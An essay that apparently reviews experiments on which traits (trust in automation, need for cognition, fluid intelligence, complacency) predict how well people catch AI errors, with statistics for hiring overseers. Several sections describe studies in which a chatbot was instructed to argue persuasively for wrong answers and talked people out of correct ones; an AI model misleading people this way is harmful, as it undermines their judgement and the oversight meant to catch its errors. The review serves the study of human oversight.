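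Fluid intelligence strongly predicted rejecting faulty advice in Study 1 but had no detectable effect on following advice in Study 2, where the measure combined correct and faulty advice. If people with high fluid intelligence follow correct advice more and faulty advice less, as good overseers should, the two tendencies would partly cancel in the combined measure and could hide the effect. Fluid intelligence would then predict sensitivity, but the published Study 2 figures can't confirm this because they don't separate the two kinds of advice.

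The results for need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy thinking, are weaker. In Study 1, people high in this trait did better when the AI was faulty, but they also consulted it less. When they did consult it, they were not reliably better at rejecting its faulty advice. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of following that advice runs from 0.36 to 1.51, so the true effect could be a large reduction or even an increase. Doing better by leaving the chatbot closed is little evidence of how well someone would review an output already on their screen.

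Study 2 offers modest evidence that frequent users of the chatbot had a slightly lower need for cognition than infrequent users. The reported p-value is below one in a billion, but the test has about 2,400 degrees of freedom, far too many for 485 people, so it must have counted each person once per puzzle. Counting each person once would give a t-value of about 2.5 instead of 6.2. Shaw and Nave also report a regression for the same question, and its result was not significant.

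The paper's main text doesn't report trait results separately for Study 3, but the pooled analyses include its data. Across all the studies, the odds of a right answer were about 16 times higher with correct AI than with faulty AI. At that ratio, an average person might score 80% with correct AI (odds of 4) and 20% with faulty AI (odds of 1/4). If a trait changed only this gap, a person one standard deviation above average in trust would score about 87% and 13%. A person equally far above average in fluid intelligence would score about 77% and 23%. For need for cognition, the scores would be about 78.5% and 21.5%, a change of about 1.5 points in each.

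Need for cognition is a stronger predictor in the last row of the table, with an odds ratio of 0.46. That row compares people who followed faulty advice with people who overrode it and then gave the right answer, so the second group had to solve the puzzle as well as doubt the chatbot. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) tells managers that the patterns across the studies are consistent, and that analytically inclined people are better protected. The patterns are consistent for trust, but those for need for cognition depend on which behaviour one counts.

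Pay may matter too. To explain need for cognition, Nave told The Capitol Forum that a person would probably multiply 1,347 by 12 for $100, but might not bother without the money unless they enjoyed that kind of thinking. If he is right, enjoyment of thinking should matter less in a job that pays people to check than where nobody rewards checking.

### What a hiring test could take from this

Fluid intelligence helps people solve these puzzles without AI, and this alone could explain its link to lower over-reliance. Ability makes little difference when the chatbot is correct, because anyone can score by copying it, but people who can solve the puzzle themselves do better when it is faulty. People with high fluid intelligence would therefore have a smaller gap between their scores with a correct and a faulty chatbot, even if they were no more suspicious of AI than anyone else. Comparing people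 of equal unaided ability would show whether this is the explanation, but participants in Study 1 who had the chatbot did no puzzles without it, and those in the other two studies did only one each.

If clever people catch more errors because they can do the task themselves, an employer should test applicants on the task. A hospital hiring someone to check discharge summaries would then need to test medical knowledge, which a two-minute reasoning test doesn't cover.

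The trust scores reflect state trust more than propensity to trust, because Shaw and Nave took their questions from a scale for rating automated systems and participants answered them just after using one. Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, instead describes the trait as general trust in technology. Participants who copied the chatbot's answers may also have rated it highly because they had relied on it. Candidates would take a hiring test before using the employer's system, so their trust scores may predict over-reliance much less well.

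All three tests were also very short, so they were probably less reliable than longer ones. Need for cognition and fluid intelligence may therefore matter more than these results suggest. But brevity can't fully explain their weaker results, because trust had the shortest questionnaire and the strongest results. The measure of behaviour was also short. Study 1 had seven puzzles, the advice was faulty on about half of them, and people consulted it on about half of those, so each person saw about two pieces of faulty advice. That is enough to compare large groups but too few to score one person.

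Reviewers also can't choose whether to see the AI's work. Shaw regards the optional chatbot as a strength, and told Dolan that showing people an AI-generated answer isn't the same as letting them decide whether and how to consult a live assistant. He is right about everyday use of AI, but a reviewer's job is closer to being shown an answer. The difference may not matter for every effect. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that wrong advice made people less willing to admit ignorance, whether they had asked for it or it simply appeared. The AI in those experiments was almost always wrong, so they can't show what happens with a system that is usually right.

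Nobody appears to have repeated Shaw and Nave's experiments, and their paper has been available only as a preprint since January 2026. The nearest later test is *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), which reports four preregistered experiments in which every participant received advice. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser who argued for an assigned answer. Those with a high need for cognition resisted persuasion best. This supports selecting for that trait, under conditions more like a reviewer's, but the adviser was sometimes right, and someone who resists all persuasion also resists good advice.

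Jones and colleagues also found that a few minutes' experience can change how far people rely on an AI. In one experiment, the AI finished by arguing for the wrong answer to the question that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence. Among participants who had received feedback on the AI's four earlier answers, it talked 67% out of their correct answer if those four had all been right, and 21% if they had all been wrong. Without feedback, the AI's record made no significant difference. An applicant's trust score could go out of date just as quickly once they start work, at least if they learn how well the system is doing.

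### The price of distrust

Whether hiring distrustful people helps, as the trust results seem to suggest, depends on how often the AI is right. Shaw and Nave divided the people in Study 2 into 315 frequent users, who consulted the chatbot at least twice, and 170 infrequent users, who consulted it once or never. The infrequent users trusted AI much less, but the two groups had almost the same average fluid intelligence.

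With no time limit, frequent users got 80.0% right when the AI was correct and 20.4% when it was faulty. Infrequent users got 51.5% right overall. If the AI is right on a share p of the puzzles, the two groups do equally well when

80.0p + 20.4(1 − p) = 51.5

which gives p = 31.1 / 59.6, or about 0.52. Frequent users therefore do better overall once the AI is right more than about 52% of the time. The same calculation for the other conditions gives break-even points between 36% and 54%.

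| Condition | Frequent users, correct AI | Frequent users, faulty AI | Infrequent users | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no time limit | 80.0% | 20.4% | 51.5% | 52% |
| Study 2, 30 seconds | 71.3% | 12.1% | 34.0% | 37% |
| Study 3, no pay or feedback | 77.2% | 26.8% | 44.7% | 36% |
| Study 3, pay and feedback | 84.8% | 40.6% | 64.6% | 54% |

Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, so ignoring it was reasonable, but few employers would deploy a system that bad. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, and no time limit, frequent users would score about 74%, while infrequent users would still score 51.5%. An employer who hired the infrequent users, the distrustful group, would get nearly twice as many wrong answers. Nave says in The Capitol Forum's transcript that if the AI is right, "it makes sense to surrender to it".

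However, copying every answer from that AI would score 90%, so neither group would be worth employing as overseers. Frequent users in the untimed condition would do better than copying only if the AI were right less than about half the time. With pay and feedback, they would do better as long as the AI was right less than about 73% of the time, because they rejected more of its errors while still accepting most of its correct answers. An employer needs people who do both, and choosing applicants who distrust AI helps at most with rejecting errors.

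Distrust can still be useful where the AI's errors do a lot of harm. If the AI is right 90% of the time and there is no time limit, infrequent users become the better choice only when a wrong final answer does more than about eight times as much harm when the AI was wrong as when it was right. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the ratio has to exceed about 90. Some medical work may meet that condition, but most office work probably doesn't.

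These calculations are limited because people chose how much to use the chatbot. The infrequent users' 51.5% mostly measures how well they solve puzzles alone. Distrustful people who had to read every chatbot answer might score higher, since a right answer to these puzzles is easier to confirm than to find, but they might also reject a lot of good work. An employer would need to know how often they do that before turning away applicants who trust AI, and data from people who hardly ever opened the chatbot can't show this.

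## Need for cognition as a predictor

In Shaw and Nave's experiments, need for cognition predicted who opened the chatbot but did not reliably predict who rejected its faulty advice. Other experiments have tested the trait as a predictor in tasks closer to a reviewer's, where the AI's answer is already on the screen. The larger ones found that it predicted little or nothing.

### The questionnaire

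Cacioppo and Petty built the 1982 scale by writing a pool of statements about thinking and keeping the 34 that separated two groups they expected to differ, university teachers and assembly-line workers. An 18-statement version followed in 1984, and in 2020 the psychologists Lins de Holanda Coelho, Hanel and Wolf cut the scale to six statements. Most of the experiments below used the six-statement version.

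Respondents rate how well each of six statements describes them, from 1 to 5. Agreeing with two of them, including "Thinking is not my idea of fun", lowers the score, so the scorer subtracts those answers from 6 before averaging all six. Someone who answers 4, 4, 2, 2, 5 and 3, with the third and fourth statements reversed, scores 4.0. In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) found a mean of 3.48 and a standard deviation of 0.76 among 288 adults, so a score of 4.0 is about two-thirds of a standard deviation above that sample's average.

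Researchers usually report the scale's reliability as Cronbach's alpha, which shows how closely people's answers to the different statements agree at one sitting. For k statements whose answers have an average correlation of r with one another,

α = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

Alpha stays high even in very short versions of the scale. *Trust and Reliance on AI in Education* (Pitts, Rani and Mildort, 2026) reports 0.86 for five statements, and *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.88 for three. To reach 0.88 with three statements, the average correlation between them has to be about 0.71, which suggests that they are nearly the same statement reworded. Alpha also doesn't measure whether people keep their rank when they take the test again. Sadowski and Gülgöz (1992) retested people on the longer scale after seven weeks and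 found a correlation of 0.88, which is good for a questionnaire.

Even a reliable scale gives only a rough estimate of one person's true score. With a reliability of 0.86 and a standard deviation of 0.76, the standard error of a score is 0.76 × √(1 − 0.86), or about 0.28. The true score of the person who got 4.0 could plausibly be anywhere from 3.4, slightly below average, to 4.6, near the top.

Need for cognition overlaps slightly with intelligence, and its correlations with reasoning tests are usually positive and often around 0.2 to 0.3. This overlap alone can produce a small correlation with error detection. For example, if need for cognition correlates 0.25 with reasoning ability, and reasoning ability correlates 0.3 with catching errors, then need for cognition will correlate about 0.08 with catching errors even if enjoying thinking contributes nothing.

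Need for cognition also overlaps moderately with actively open-minded thinking, which is a willingness to look for evidence against one's own view and to change one's mind. The difference could matter for oversight, because someone who enjoys thinking hard can still use that effort to find reasons to accept the AI's answer.

### From enjoying thought to catching errors

The usual argument for selecting overseers with a high need for cognition is that people who enjoy thinking should check more. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites research in fields from advertising to health communication in which high scorers sought more information and processed it more deeply. An overseer who treats AI outputs this way should find more of their errors.

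This argument depends on two correlations, one between need for cognition and checking, and one between checking and catching errors. If each is 0.3 and need for cognition helps only through checking, its correlation with errors caught is 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. Need for cognition could therefore improve oversight in this way and still be of little use for selecting people. The effect should be weakest where reviewers lack the knowledge to recognise an error, because checking more carefully would not help them find it.

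Studies of the trait also measure different outcomes that are easy to confuse. Some measure whether people high in the trait use AI less, some whether they reject its wrong advice, and some whether they get more answers right. They may get more answers right only because they are better at the task, and the experiments below generally didn't measure how well people did without AI.

### Using AI less

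In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 498 American adults four small tasks each, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medalist, with a chatbot below the answer box. People prompted the chatbot on 47% of the tasks, although it didn't save them significant time. Yu and colleagues had expected people who enjoy thinking to use it less, but found no significant effect (coefficient −0.07, odds ratio 0.93, p = 0.50). If the coefficient is per point on the need-for-cognition scale, scoring one point higher would correspond to using the chatbot on about 45% of tasks instead of 47%.

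The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of roughly 0.76 to 1.14, which excludes Shaw and Nave's estimate of 0.65 for opening their chatbot. Perhaps enjoyment of thinking matters for tricky puzzles but not for dull sums.

Some participants prompted the chatbot only to double-check their own answer or out of curiosity, so prompting it doesn't necessarily mean deferring to it. In a separate sample of 600 people, participants expected help from an AI or another person to save them about five seconds more for each point lower they scored on the need for cognition scale.

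### Rejecting wrong advice

Pitts, Rani and Mildort tested whether people who enjoy thinking are better at rejecting an AI's errors. They asked 432 undergraduates in computing courses to read 14 short pieces of Python code and work out what each would print. A chatbot recommended an answer to each problem and explained its reasoning, but six of the 14 recommendations contained a deliberate error. Students could ask it follow-up questions. The main outcome was appropriate reliance, the share of problems on which a student followed correct advice or rejected wrong advice.

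Students followed the misleading advice 86% of the time and rejected correct advice 2.4% of the time. Their appropriate reliance averaged 61.8%, while someone who accepted all the advice without reading it would have scored 57.1%. The average acceptance rates give a signal-detection sensitivity (d′) of about 0.9 and a response bias (c) of about 1.5, so the students had some ability to tell good advice from bad but were strongly biased towards accepting it.

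Need for cognition was almost uncorrelated with appropriate reliance (r = 0.04, p = 0.40). With 432 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.13, which rules out anything but a small relationship in this group.

Pitts and colleagues found that need for cognition mattered slightly more among students who trusted the chatbot less. In their model, for students one standard deviation below average trust, a need for cognition one standard deviation higher predicted a score 1.5 points higher, or about a fifth of one problem. For students one standard deviation above average trust, it predicted a score half a point lower. The interaction was only just significant (p = 0.040) and was one of four the researchers tested. They also measured trust after the task, so some students may have trusted the chatbot less because they had caught its errors.

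An earlier pilot with the same kind of task had much more promising results. In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025) tested 50 students and found a correlation of 0.37 between need for cognition and appropriate reliance. Need for cognition did not correlate significantly with over-reliance, but its correlation with under-reliance was −0.31, meaning that students with high scores rejected good advice less often. That is useful in an overseer, but it is different from the vigilance that people usually expect need for cognition to bring.

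The persuasion experiments by Jones and colleagues also count in the trait's favour.

### Getting more answers right

The best-known positive result comes from *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), in which participants swapped ingredients to lower the carbohydrates in a meal, with advice from a simulated AI. According to Cau and Spano's summary, people high in need for cognition generally did better at the task and found it less demanding. Buçinca and colleagues found this in what they call a limited internal audit, which they ran mainly to see whether their cognitive forcing interventions, meant to make people think, helped some groups more than others.

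Cau and Spano found no such advantage in their own experiment. Their 288 participants used 11 facts about each applicant to decide whether to approve a loan. One group worked alone, and the others also saw an AI's prediction, in most cases with an explanation. Everyone practised on eight applications with feedback, then decided eight more without it. The AI was right on five of those last eight. Participants earned a small bonus for each correct decision.

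The researchers split people at the median score and compared the halves. The difference in accuracy was 0.03 in log-odds (standard error 0.10), an odds ratio of 1.03 with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.85 to 1.25. If the lower half got 60% of decisions right, the upper half could plausibly have got from 56% to 65% right. Splitting at the median discards information because it treats someone just above the median like someone at the top of the scale, but an analysis of the full scores found no relationship with accuracy either.

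Cau and Spano also tested part of the mechanism. They expected high scorers to find the task easier and to rank the AI's explanation above its prediction and confidence, and low scorers to do the reverse. Both groups found the task about equally hard, and both ranked the explanation below the applicant's details but above the prediction and confidence. Because these rankings are self-reports of what influenced people, they are weak evidence of how deeply anyone checked.

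Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) found a contrary result in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They asked 214 people to review AI-generated plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Reviewers wrote feedback, which the researchers counted as accurate if it identified the error or correctly said there was none.

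In their statistical model, each increase in actively open-minded thinking multiplied the odds of accurate feedback by 0.72 (p < 0.001), so the people most willing to question their own views did worse. The figure for need for cognition was 1.21, which was not significant (p = 0.07).

Both effects may be reversed. In the raw results, reviewers prompted to examine the plan's assumptions gave the most accurate feedback, and everyone did worse on plans that contained errors. In the model, that group has the lowest accuracy, and people do better on plans with errors. The simplest explanation is that the model predicts mistakes instead of correct answers. If so, open-minded thinkers did better (odds ratio about 1.39), while people who enjoy thinking did slightly worse (about 0.83).

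A reversal would also make sense of Ghosh and colleagues' finding that open-minded thinkers changed their first rating of a plan less often, since they may have had less to correct. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) provides some independent support for separating the two traits. In that study, how much people learned from AI explanations varied with open-minded thinking but not with need for cognition. Until someone reruns the analysis of the writing plans, however, employers shouldn't use it as evidence for or against either trait.

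### The results on a common scale

The table converts the other estimates into percentage points for a person one standard deviation above average in need for cognition. The conversions are approximate because they assume that Yu and colleagues' participants had the same spread of scores as Cau and Spano's, that 60% of loan decisions were right, and that appropriate reliance varied as much in the pilot as in the larger study.

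| Study | People | Outcome | Change, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 498 | Used the AI | −1 (−5 to 3) |
| Shaw and Nave, Study 1 | 238 | Followed faulty advice after asking for it | −5 (−21 to 6) |
| Pitts and colleagues, pilot | 50 | Appropriate reliance | 4 (1 to 6) |
| Pitts and colleagues, larger study | 432 | Appropriate reliance | 0.4 (−0.6 to 1.4) |
| Cau and Spano | 288 | Correct loan decisions | 0.5 (−2.5 to 3.3) |

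The two most precise estimates of performance are both about half a point. Shaw and Nave's estimate is ten times as large, but its interval is wide enough to be compatible with the others.

### Why the studies disagree

Short questionnaires can explain very little of the weak results for need for cognition. If the true correlation were 0.30, a scale with a reliability of 0.86 would still show about 0.28. Noise in the outcome measure doesn't explain the weak result in the larger student study either. The spread of scores on the six misleading problems implies a reliability of about 0.83, and trust in the chatbot had a correlation of −0.42 with the same measure of appropriate reliance.

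A narrow range of participants could lower the correlation further. If the correlation is 0.2 among adults in general, and computing students vary only half as much in how much they enjoy thinking, the correlation among the students would be about 0.10. But the trait predicted nothing in Yu and colleagues' representative sample of American adults or among Cau and Spano's participants, who varied widely.

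Cau and Spano suggest that their task was too complex even for people who like thinking. This is plausible for loans, since their participants had almost no experience of lending and most of the evidence was in a table of figures. It doesn't explain the student study, where anyone who knew Python could find the error by tracing the code line by line. Complexity also doesn't account for all of the earlier null results that Cau and Spano review, which come from tasks as varied as solving mazes, judging job applications and dating paintings.

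A small true effect that small studies sometimes exaggerate fits the evidence better. If the real correlation were 0.10, a study of 50 people would have about a 10% chance of finding a significant result. The correlation in the study would have to be at least 0.28 to be significant, so a significant result would overstate the effect almost three times.

In the student pilot, appropriate reliance correlated with need for cognition (0.37), confidence in programming (0.33) and self-rated programming knowledge (0.37). In the larger study, these correlations fell to 0.04, 0.02 and −0.04. Because all three fell together, the most likely explanation is chance or something about the pilot's 50 students. The pilot's need for cognition questions also asked specifically about enjoying programming problems, so they may have measured interest in programming as much as a general enjoyment of thinking.

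Need for cognition looks most useful on tasks involving puzzles and meals, where a layperson who stops to think can find the mistake. An employer could reasonably expect it to help a little more with checking everyday reasoning than with checking specialist work, though no experiment has compared the two directly.

### What a score is worth in hiring

Suppose an employer has two applicants and hires the one who scores higher. If scores on both measures follow normal curves, the chance that this person is also the better checker is

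1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

where r is the correlation between the questionnaire and checking, and the arcsine is in radians. With the larger student study's estimate of 0.04, the chance is 51%. At the top of its confidence interval, 0.13, it is 54%. Even the pilot's 0.37 would give only 62%.

These figures don't justify hiring or rejecting anyone based on their need for cognition. They also depend on honest answers, and applicants can easily guess which answers an employer wants. The scale is cheap enough that it might pay for itself over thousands of hires even if the gain were tiny, but an employer would struggle to find out whether there was any gain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10 among its own staff, it would have to score about 780 reviewers on both the questionnaire and a test of how well they check outputs.

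## Trust in automation as a predictor

In the larger student experiment by Pitts and colleagues, trust in the chatbot correlated at −0.42 with appropriate reliance, about ten times the size of the correlation for need for cognition. Trust was also the most consistent predictor in Shaw and Nave's experiments. These results may not mean that distrustful people make better overseers. Both teams measured trust after people had used the AI, which an employer can rarely do with applicants. Both also used an AI that was wrong nearly half the time, which favours anyone inclined to doubt it.

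### What the questionnaires measure

An employer can measure anyone's propensity to trust automation, because the questions don't concern a particular system. Jessup and colleagues (2019) reworded six statements about trusting technology in general so that they were about automated agents. Respondents rate, for example, how much they agree that relying on automated agents for help is a good idea.

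The usual scale for state trust comes from Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000). Respondents rate 12 statements about one system, some expressing trust ("The system is reliable") and some distrust ("The system is deceptive"). Applicants can't sensibly rate software they have never used. If the employer let them try it first, it could count the errors they catch instead of measuring their trust.

Complacency potential is a person's general tendency to check automation too little. The original 1993 scale mentions video recorders and library card catalogues, and mostly measures how favourably people view automation. In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, Merritt and colleagues replaced that scale with ten statements about what people do with automation when they are busy.

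| What the score describes | Questionnaire | A typical statement, paraphrased | Can applicants answer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity to trust | Jessup and colleagues | Relying on automated agents is a good idea | Yes |
| State trust | Jian and colleagues | This system is reliable | Only after using the system |
| Complacency potential | Merritt and colleagues | Constantly watching automation wastes time | Yes |

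### Testing the complacency scale

Merritt and colleagues gave their ten statements to 500 online workers and kept the answers of 475. They ran a factor analysis, which finds groups of statements that people tend to answer alike, on a random half of the sample. It produced two groups, which they confirmed in the other half. One group has five statements about handing work to automation, and the other has five about watching it afterwards.

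The scores for handing over work and for monitoring correlated at only 0.14, so Merritt and colleagues recommend treating them as separate scales. Propensity to trust correlated at 0.56 with the score for handing over work but only 0.16 with the monitoring score. This makes sense, because a busy person may stop watching a system they don't particularly trust.

To see whether the scale predicted anything, the researchers asked the same people to imagine being very busy in five situations, such as riding in a self-driving car, and to say how often they would monitor the automation. The monitoring score had a correlation of −0.38 with these answers, meaning that people who thought watching was a waste of time expected to do less of it. Propensity to trust managed −0.15 and the 1993 scale −0.08. (The paper's abstract gives −0.42 for the monitoring score, but that is a regression coefficient.)

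The scale's correlation of 0.38 is with what people say they would do, not with how they actually monitor. Someone who has just agreed that watching automation is a waste of time is unlikely to say a few minutes later that they would watch it constantly, so the two sets of answers would agree somewhat even if neither were related to real monitoring. Suppose that what people say about monitoring correlates 0.3 with what they do, and that the scale predicts real monitoring only through what they say. Its correlation with real monitoring would then be about 0.11 (0.38 × 0.3), and its correlation with errors caught would probably be lower still. Merritt and colleagues recommend testing the scale with eye-tracking, and with professionals in safety-critical jobs, who may answer differently from online workers. Employers have no good reason to use the scale in hiring until those tests are done.

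### From propensity to trust, and from trust to reliance

A propensity-to-trust score can help select overseers if people with high scores come to trust the employer's system more, and if people who trust it more accept more of its output. Reasonable evidence supports the first link. *Impacts of Personal Characteristics on User Trust in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2022) reports that, among 148 people using text chatbots that make recommendations, those with a higher propensity to trust had more trust in the chatbot. Riedl's *Is trust in artificial intelligence systems related to user personality?* (2022), a review of 58 studies, found significant relationships between personality traits and trust in AI systems.

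The link may be small, however. A 2011 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of studies) by Hancock and colleagues found that trust in robots depended mainly on how well the robot performed, with little evidence that the person's characteristics mattered. Only ten studies contributed correlations, and trusting a robot differs from trusting a written summary. Still, a person's propensity to trust plausibly matters most when they first use a system and less once they have seen it work.

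The second link, from trust to reliance, is weak. In a 2024 review, *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens found that the average correlation across people between trusting automation and depending on it was quite low. When automation became more reliable, people's trust ratings also rose about twice as fast as their dependence on it.

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, also found a weak link between trusting a chatbot and following its advice. They asked 407 people in the UK whether to approve a budget that experts recommended for the risks of an imaginary flood barrier. A chatbot then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Of the people who had first approved the budget, 54% to 60% rejected it afterwards, depending on the chatbot's style. People who considered the chatbot competent were somewhat more likely to follow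 it (standardised coefficient 0.21, p = 0.04), but emotional trust in it made no significant difference.

In an experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who rated their own AI literacy more highly considered the chatbot less competent, yet followed it more. An applicant who sounds well informed and sceptical in an interview may therefore still do what the AI suggests. But the researchers measured trust after the decision, and the budget task had no right answer, so the experiment can't show who relied on the chatbot too much.

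Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2022), in *Automated decision aids*, offer an account of how trust can affect decisions. Their participants looked for conflicts between aircraft in an air traffic control task, with an aid that was right either 75% or 95% of the time. The researchers fitted a model in which a person builds up evidence for each possible answer until one has enough. Some participants weighed the less reliable aid's advice against what they saw. With the more reliable aid, participants tended to count the advice itself as evidence, and those who trusted the aid more did this more. As expected if people count advice as evidence, participants were more accurate than people without an aid when the aid was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

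Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues go further in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (2025), saying that questionnaires about trust in AI have not predicted people's reliance on it. The three works they cite give this little direct support. Riedl's review is mainly about whether personality predicts trust, rather than whether trust predicts reliance. The group's earlier experiment, *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2024), found marginal correlations between over-reliance and the Big Five, broad personality traits such as agreeableness and neuroticism. The third work, by Kahr and colleagues, is about how the timing of an AI's errors affects people's willingness to follow its advice. The claim may well be right, but Patton and Wickens's review is better evidence for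 it.

Swaroop and colleagues didn't give their participants a trust questionnaire either. They used behaviour on just two logic puzzles with deliberately wrong advice to sort 147 people into a more over-reliant and a less over-reliant half, with 92% accuracy. Adding personality scores didn't improve the accuracy. The 92% is probably inflated, because the researchers defined the halves by behaviour in the same ten minutes that included the two puzzles.

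### How people respond to an adviser's record

State trust changes with experience, and the four experiments by Jones and colleagues tested how well reliance keeps up with an AI's record. The researchers instructed a language model to argue for an assigned answer, whether or not it was true. In one question, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, and the participant has to say whether the jar was half full on day 5 or day 9. (It was day 9.)

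The adviser established a track record in the first four conversations by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer. The table shows how often it persuaded the participant in that final conversation.

| Experiment | Sure of own answer? | Feedback on earlier answers? | Adviser always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
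|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 123 students | No | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: 128 students | No | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: 203 students | Yes | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: same group | Yes | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4: 140 adults, AI adviser | Yes | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: 123 adults, human adviser | Yes | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The adviser's record mattered only when people had feedback. Without it, an adviser that had been wrong four times out of four still talked 48% of people out of an answer that they had been sure of and that was correct. (The gap between 48% and 38% could be due to chance.)

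The 61% in the first experiment overstates the adviser's influence, because participants were so unsure of their own answers that, by the researchers' calculation, about 40% would have switched by chance. The always-wrong adviser still led significantly more of them to switch, even though they had just seen it fail four times.

Much of the adviser's success came from its arguments. In Experiment 3, 42% of the students who had a conversation with the adviser adopted its answer, compared with 17% of another 217 students who saw only a one-line hint giving that answer. Overseers of AI-written reports usually see a fluent argument for the conclusion too, so they may be more like the students who had a conversation.

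In Experiment 4, the AI won 83% of disagreements in the first conversation, before it had any record, while human advisers won 50%. The AI didn't win significantly more often after a run of right answers, but it won less often after mistakes. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these systems starts high and is lost rather than gained. If most applicants start out relying heavily on AI, an employer will learn less from a questionnaire about their initial trust than from a test of how they respond to errors.

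People also doubted the always-wrong adviser more than their decisions showed. In Experiment 1, they rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7. In Experiment 2, without feedback, they rated it as making mistakes more often than the always-right adviser, with averages of 4.0 and 3.0 on a seven-point scale, yet they had followed both about equally often in the last conversation. A state trust questionnaire could therefore record doubts that don't show in a person's decisions.

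The first three experiments included a questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion. People who scored one standard deviation above average on it were 3.9 percentage points more likely to give in. Need for cognition, one of its ten subscales, accounted for most of this, and people one standard deviation higher in it were 3.9 points less likely to give in. After correction for multiple tests, its effect on people's answers just missed significance (p = 0.054), but its effect on their confidence remained significant. The analysis adjusted for whether the adviser was right, but it didn't test whether people high in need for cognition resisted false claims in particular.

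People who rated their expertise in physics, logic or probability higher gave better answers at the start but were no more resistant to the adviser. This is a reason not to rely on applicants' ratings of their own knowledge. The result provides little evidence about real experts, because only 3% of the ratings were "Advanced".

### Why low trust is not good judgement

Distrust makes a person more willing to reject an AI's output but doesn't by itself help them tell which outputs should be rejected. In signal detection terms, it lowers response bias (c) and may leave sensitivity (d′) unchanged.

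Suppose four reviewers each check 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. The first three are equally good at telling wrong outputs from right ones and differ only in how much they trust the AI. (The reviewers are invented, and the results follow from the formulas for d′ and c.)

| Reviewer | d′ | c | Errors missed, out of 50 | Good outputs rejected, out of 950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 1.5 | 0.75 | 25 | 63 |
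| Neutral | 1.5 | 0 | 11 | 215 |
| Distrustful | 1.5 | −0.75 | 3 | 475 |
| Trusting and more skilled | 2.5 | 0.75 | 15 | 22 |

An employer who counted only missed errors would hire the distrustful reviewer, who rejects half of all good outputs. This reviewer catches about 22 more errors than the trusting reviewer of equal skill but rejects about 412 more good outputs, or about 19 for each extra error caught. The more skilled reviewer catches more errors than the trusting reviewer and rejects fewer good outputs, while trusting the AI just as much.

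Under-reliance of this kind is easy to overlook because many experiments give it little chance to appear. The students tested by Pitts and colleagues accepted nearly all the correct advice, so almost all the differences between their scores came from the misleading problems, where more doubt could only help. The correlation of −0.42 between trust and appropriate reliance shows that distrust is useful among people who accept nearly everything from an AI that is wrong 43% of the time, but employers can't use it to predict how distrust would affect the work of a reviewer whose AI is wrong 5% of the time.

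In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, distrust may even have made judgement worse. They had expected people to become better at telling true arguments from false ones after an adviser had repeatedly misled them. Instead, people whose adviser had always been wrong shifted their confidence less towards true claims, relative to false ones, than people whose adviser had always been right. The difference was about 28 points on a scale from −100 to 100. This may be a fluke, because the comparison included only 76 people, it was one of 22 tests in the experiment (p = 0.04), and the two groups' actual answers did not differ significantly. Even so, the result gives no evidence that people who had learned to distrust the adviser became more discerning.

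Being confident in an initially correct answer did help. When Jones and colleagues pooled their experiments, true arguments were only about one percentage point more persuasive than false ones among people who were 50% confident in their first answer, but about 17 points more persuasive among those who were 90% confident. Nearly all of this difference came from people who were initially right. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, their estimated chance of being persuaded fell from 82% to 60%, compared with a fall from 83% to 77% for people who were initially wrong. This fits the idea that knowledge of the subject improves sensitivity, whereas general suspicion mainly moves the threshold.

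### Trust that follows evidence

A selector should look for people whose trust rises when a system proves reliable and falls when it doesn't. They can check a good system's output more lightly and slow down when the system gets worse.

Trust based on a system's record is no substitute for checking individual outputs. In Experiment 3, an adviser that had been right four times out of four persuaded 67% of people to give up a correct answer. They over-relied on the adviser, but deferring was reasonable given its record and the fact that about 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. An overseer has to catch this kind of failure, and so needs to test the output against something other than the system's record.

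Swaroop and colleagues found a way to distinguish people who check that an AI's recommendation works and then accept it from people who ignore the AI. Participants solved logic puzzles to choose medicines for imaginary aliens, and the AI recommended the best medicine, a workable but inferior one or a wrong one. In the second half of the first experiment, the less over-reliant participants accepted 58% of workable recommendations but only 22% of wrong ones. This suggests that they checked whether the recommendation worked and then moved on, because someone who ignored the AI would seldom choose either kind. In the second experiment, people who ignored the AI were also much slower than everyone else. A selection test could likewise include acceptable but imperfect outputs, as long as the employer decides beforehand what counts as good enough.

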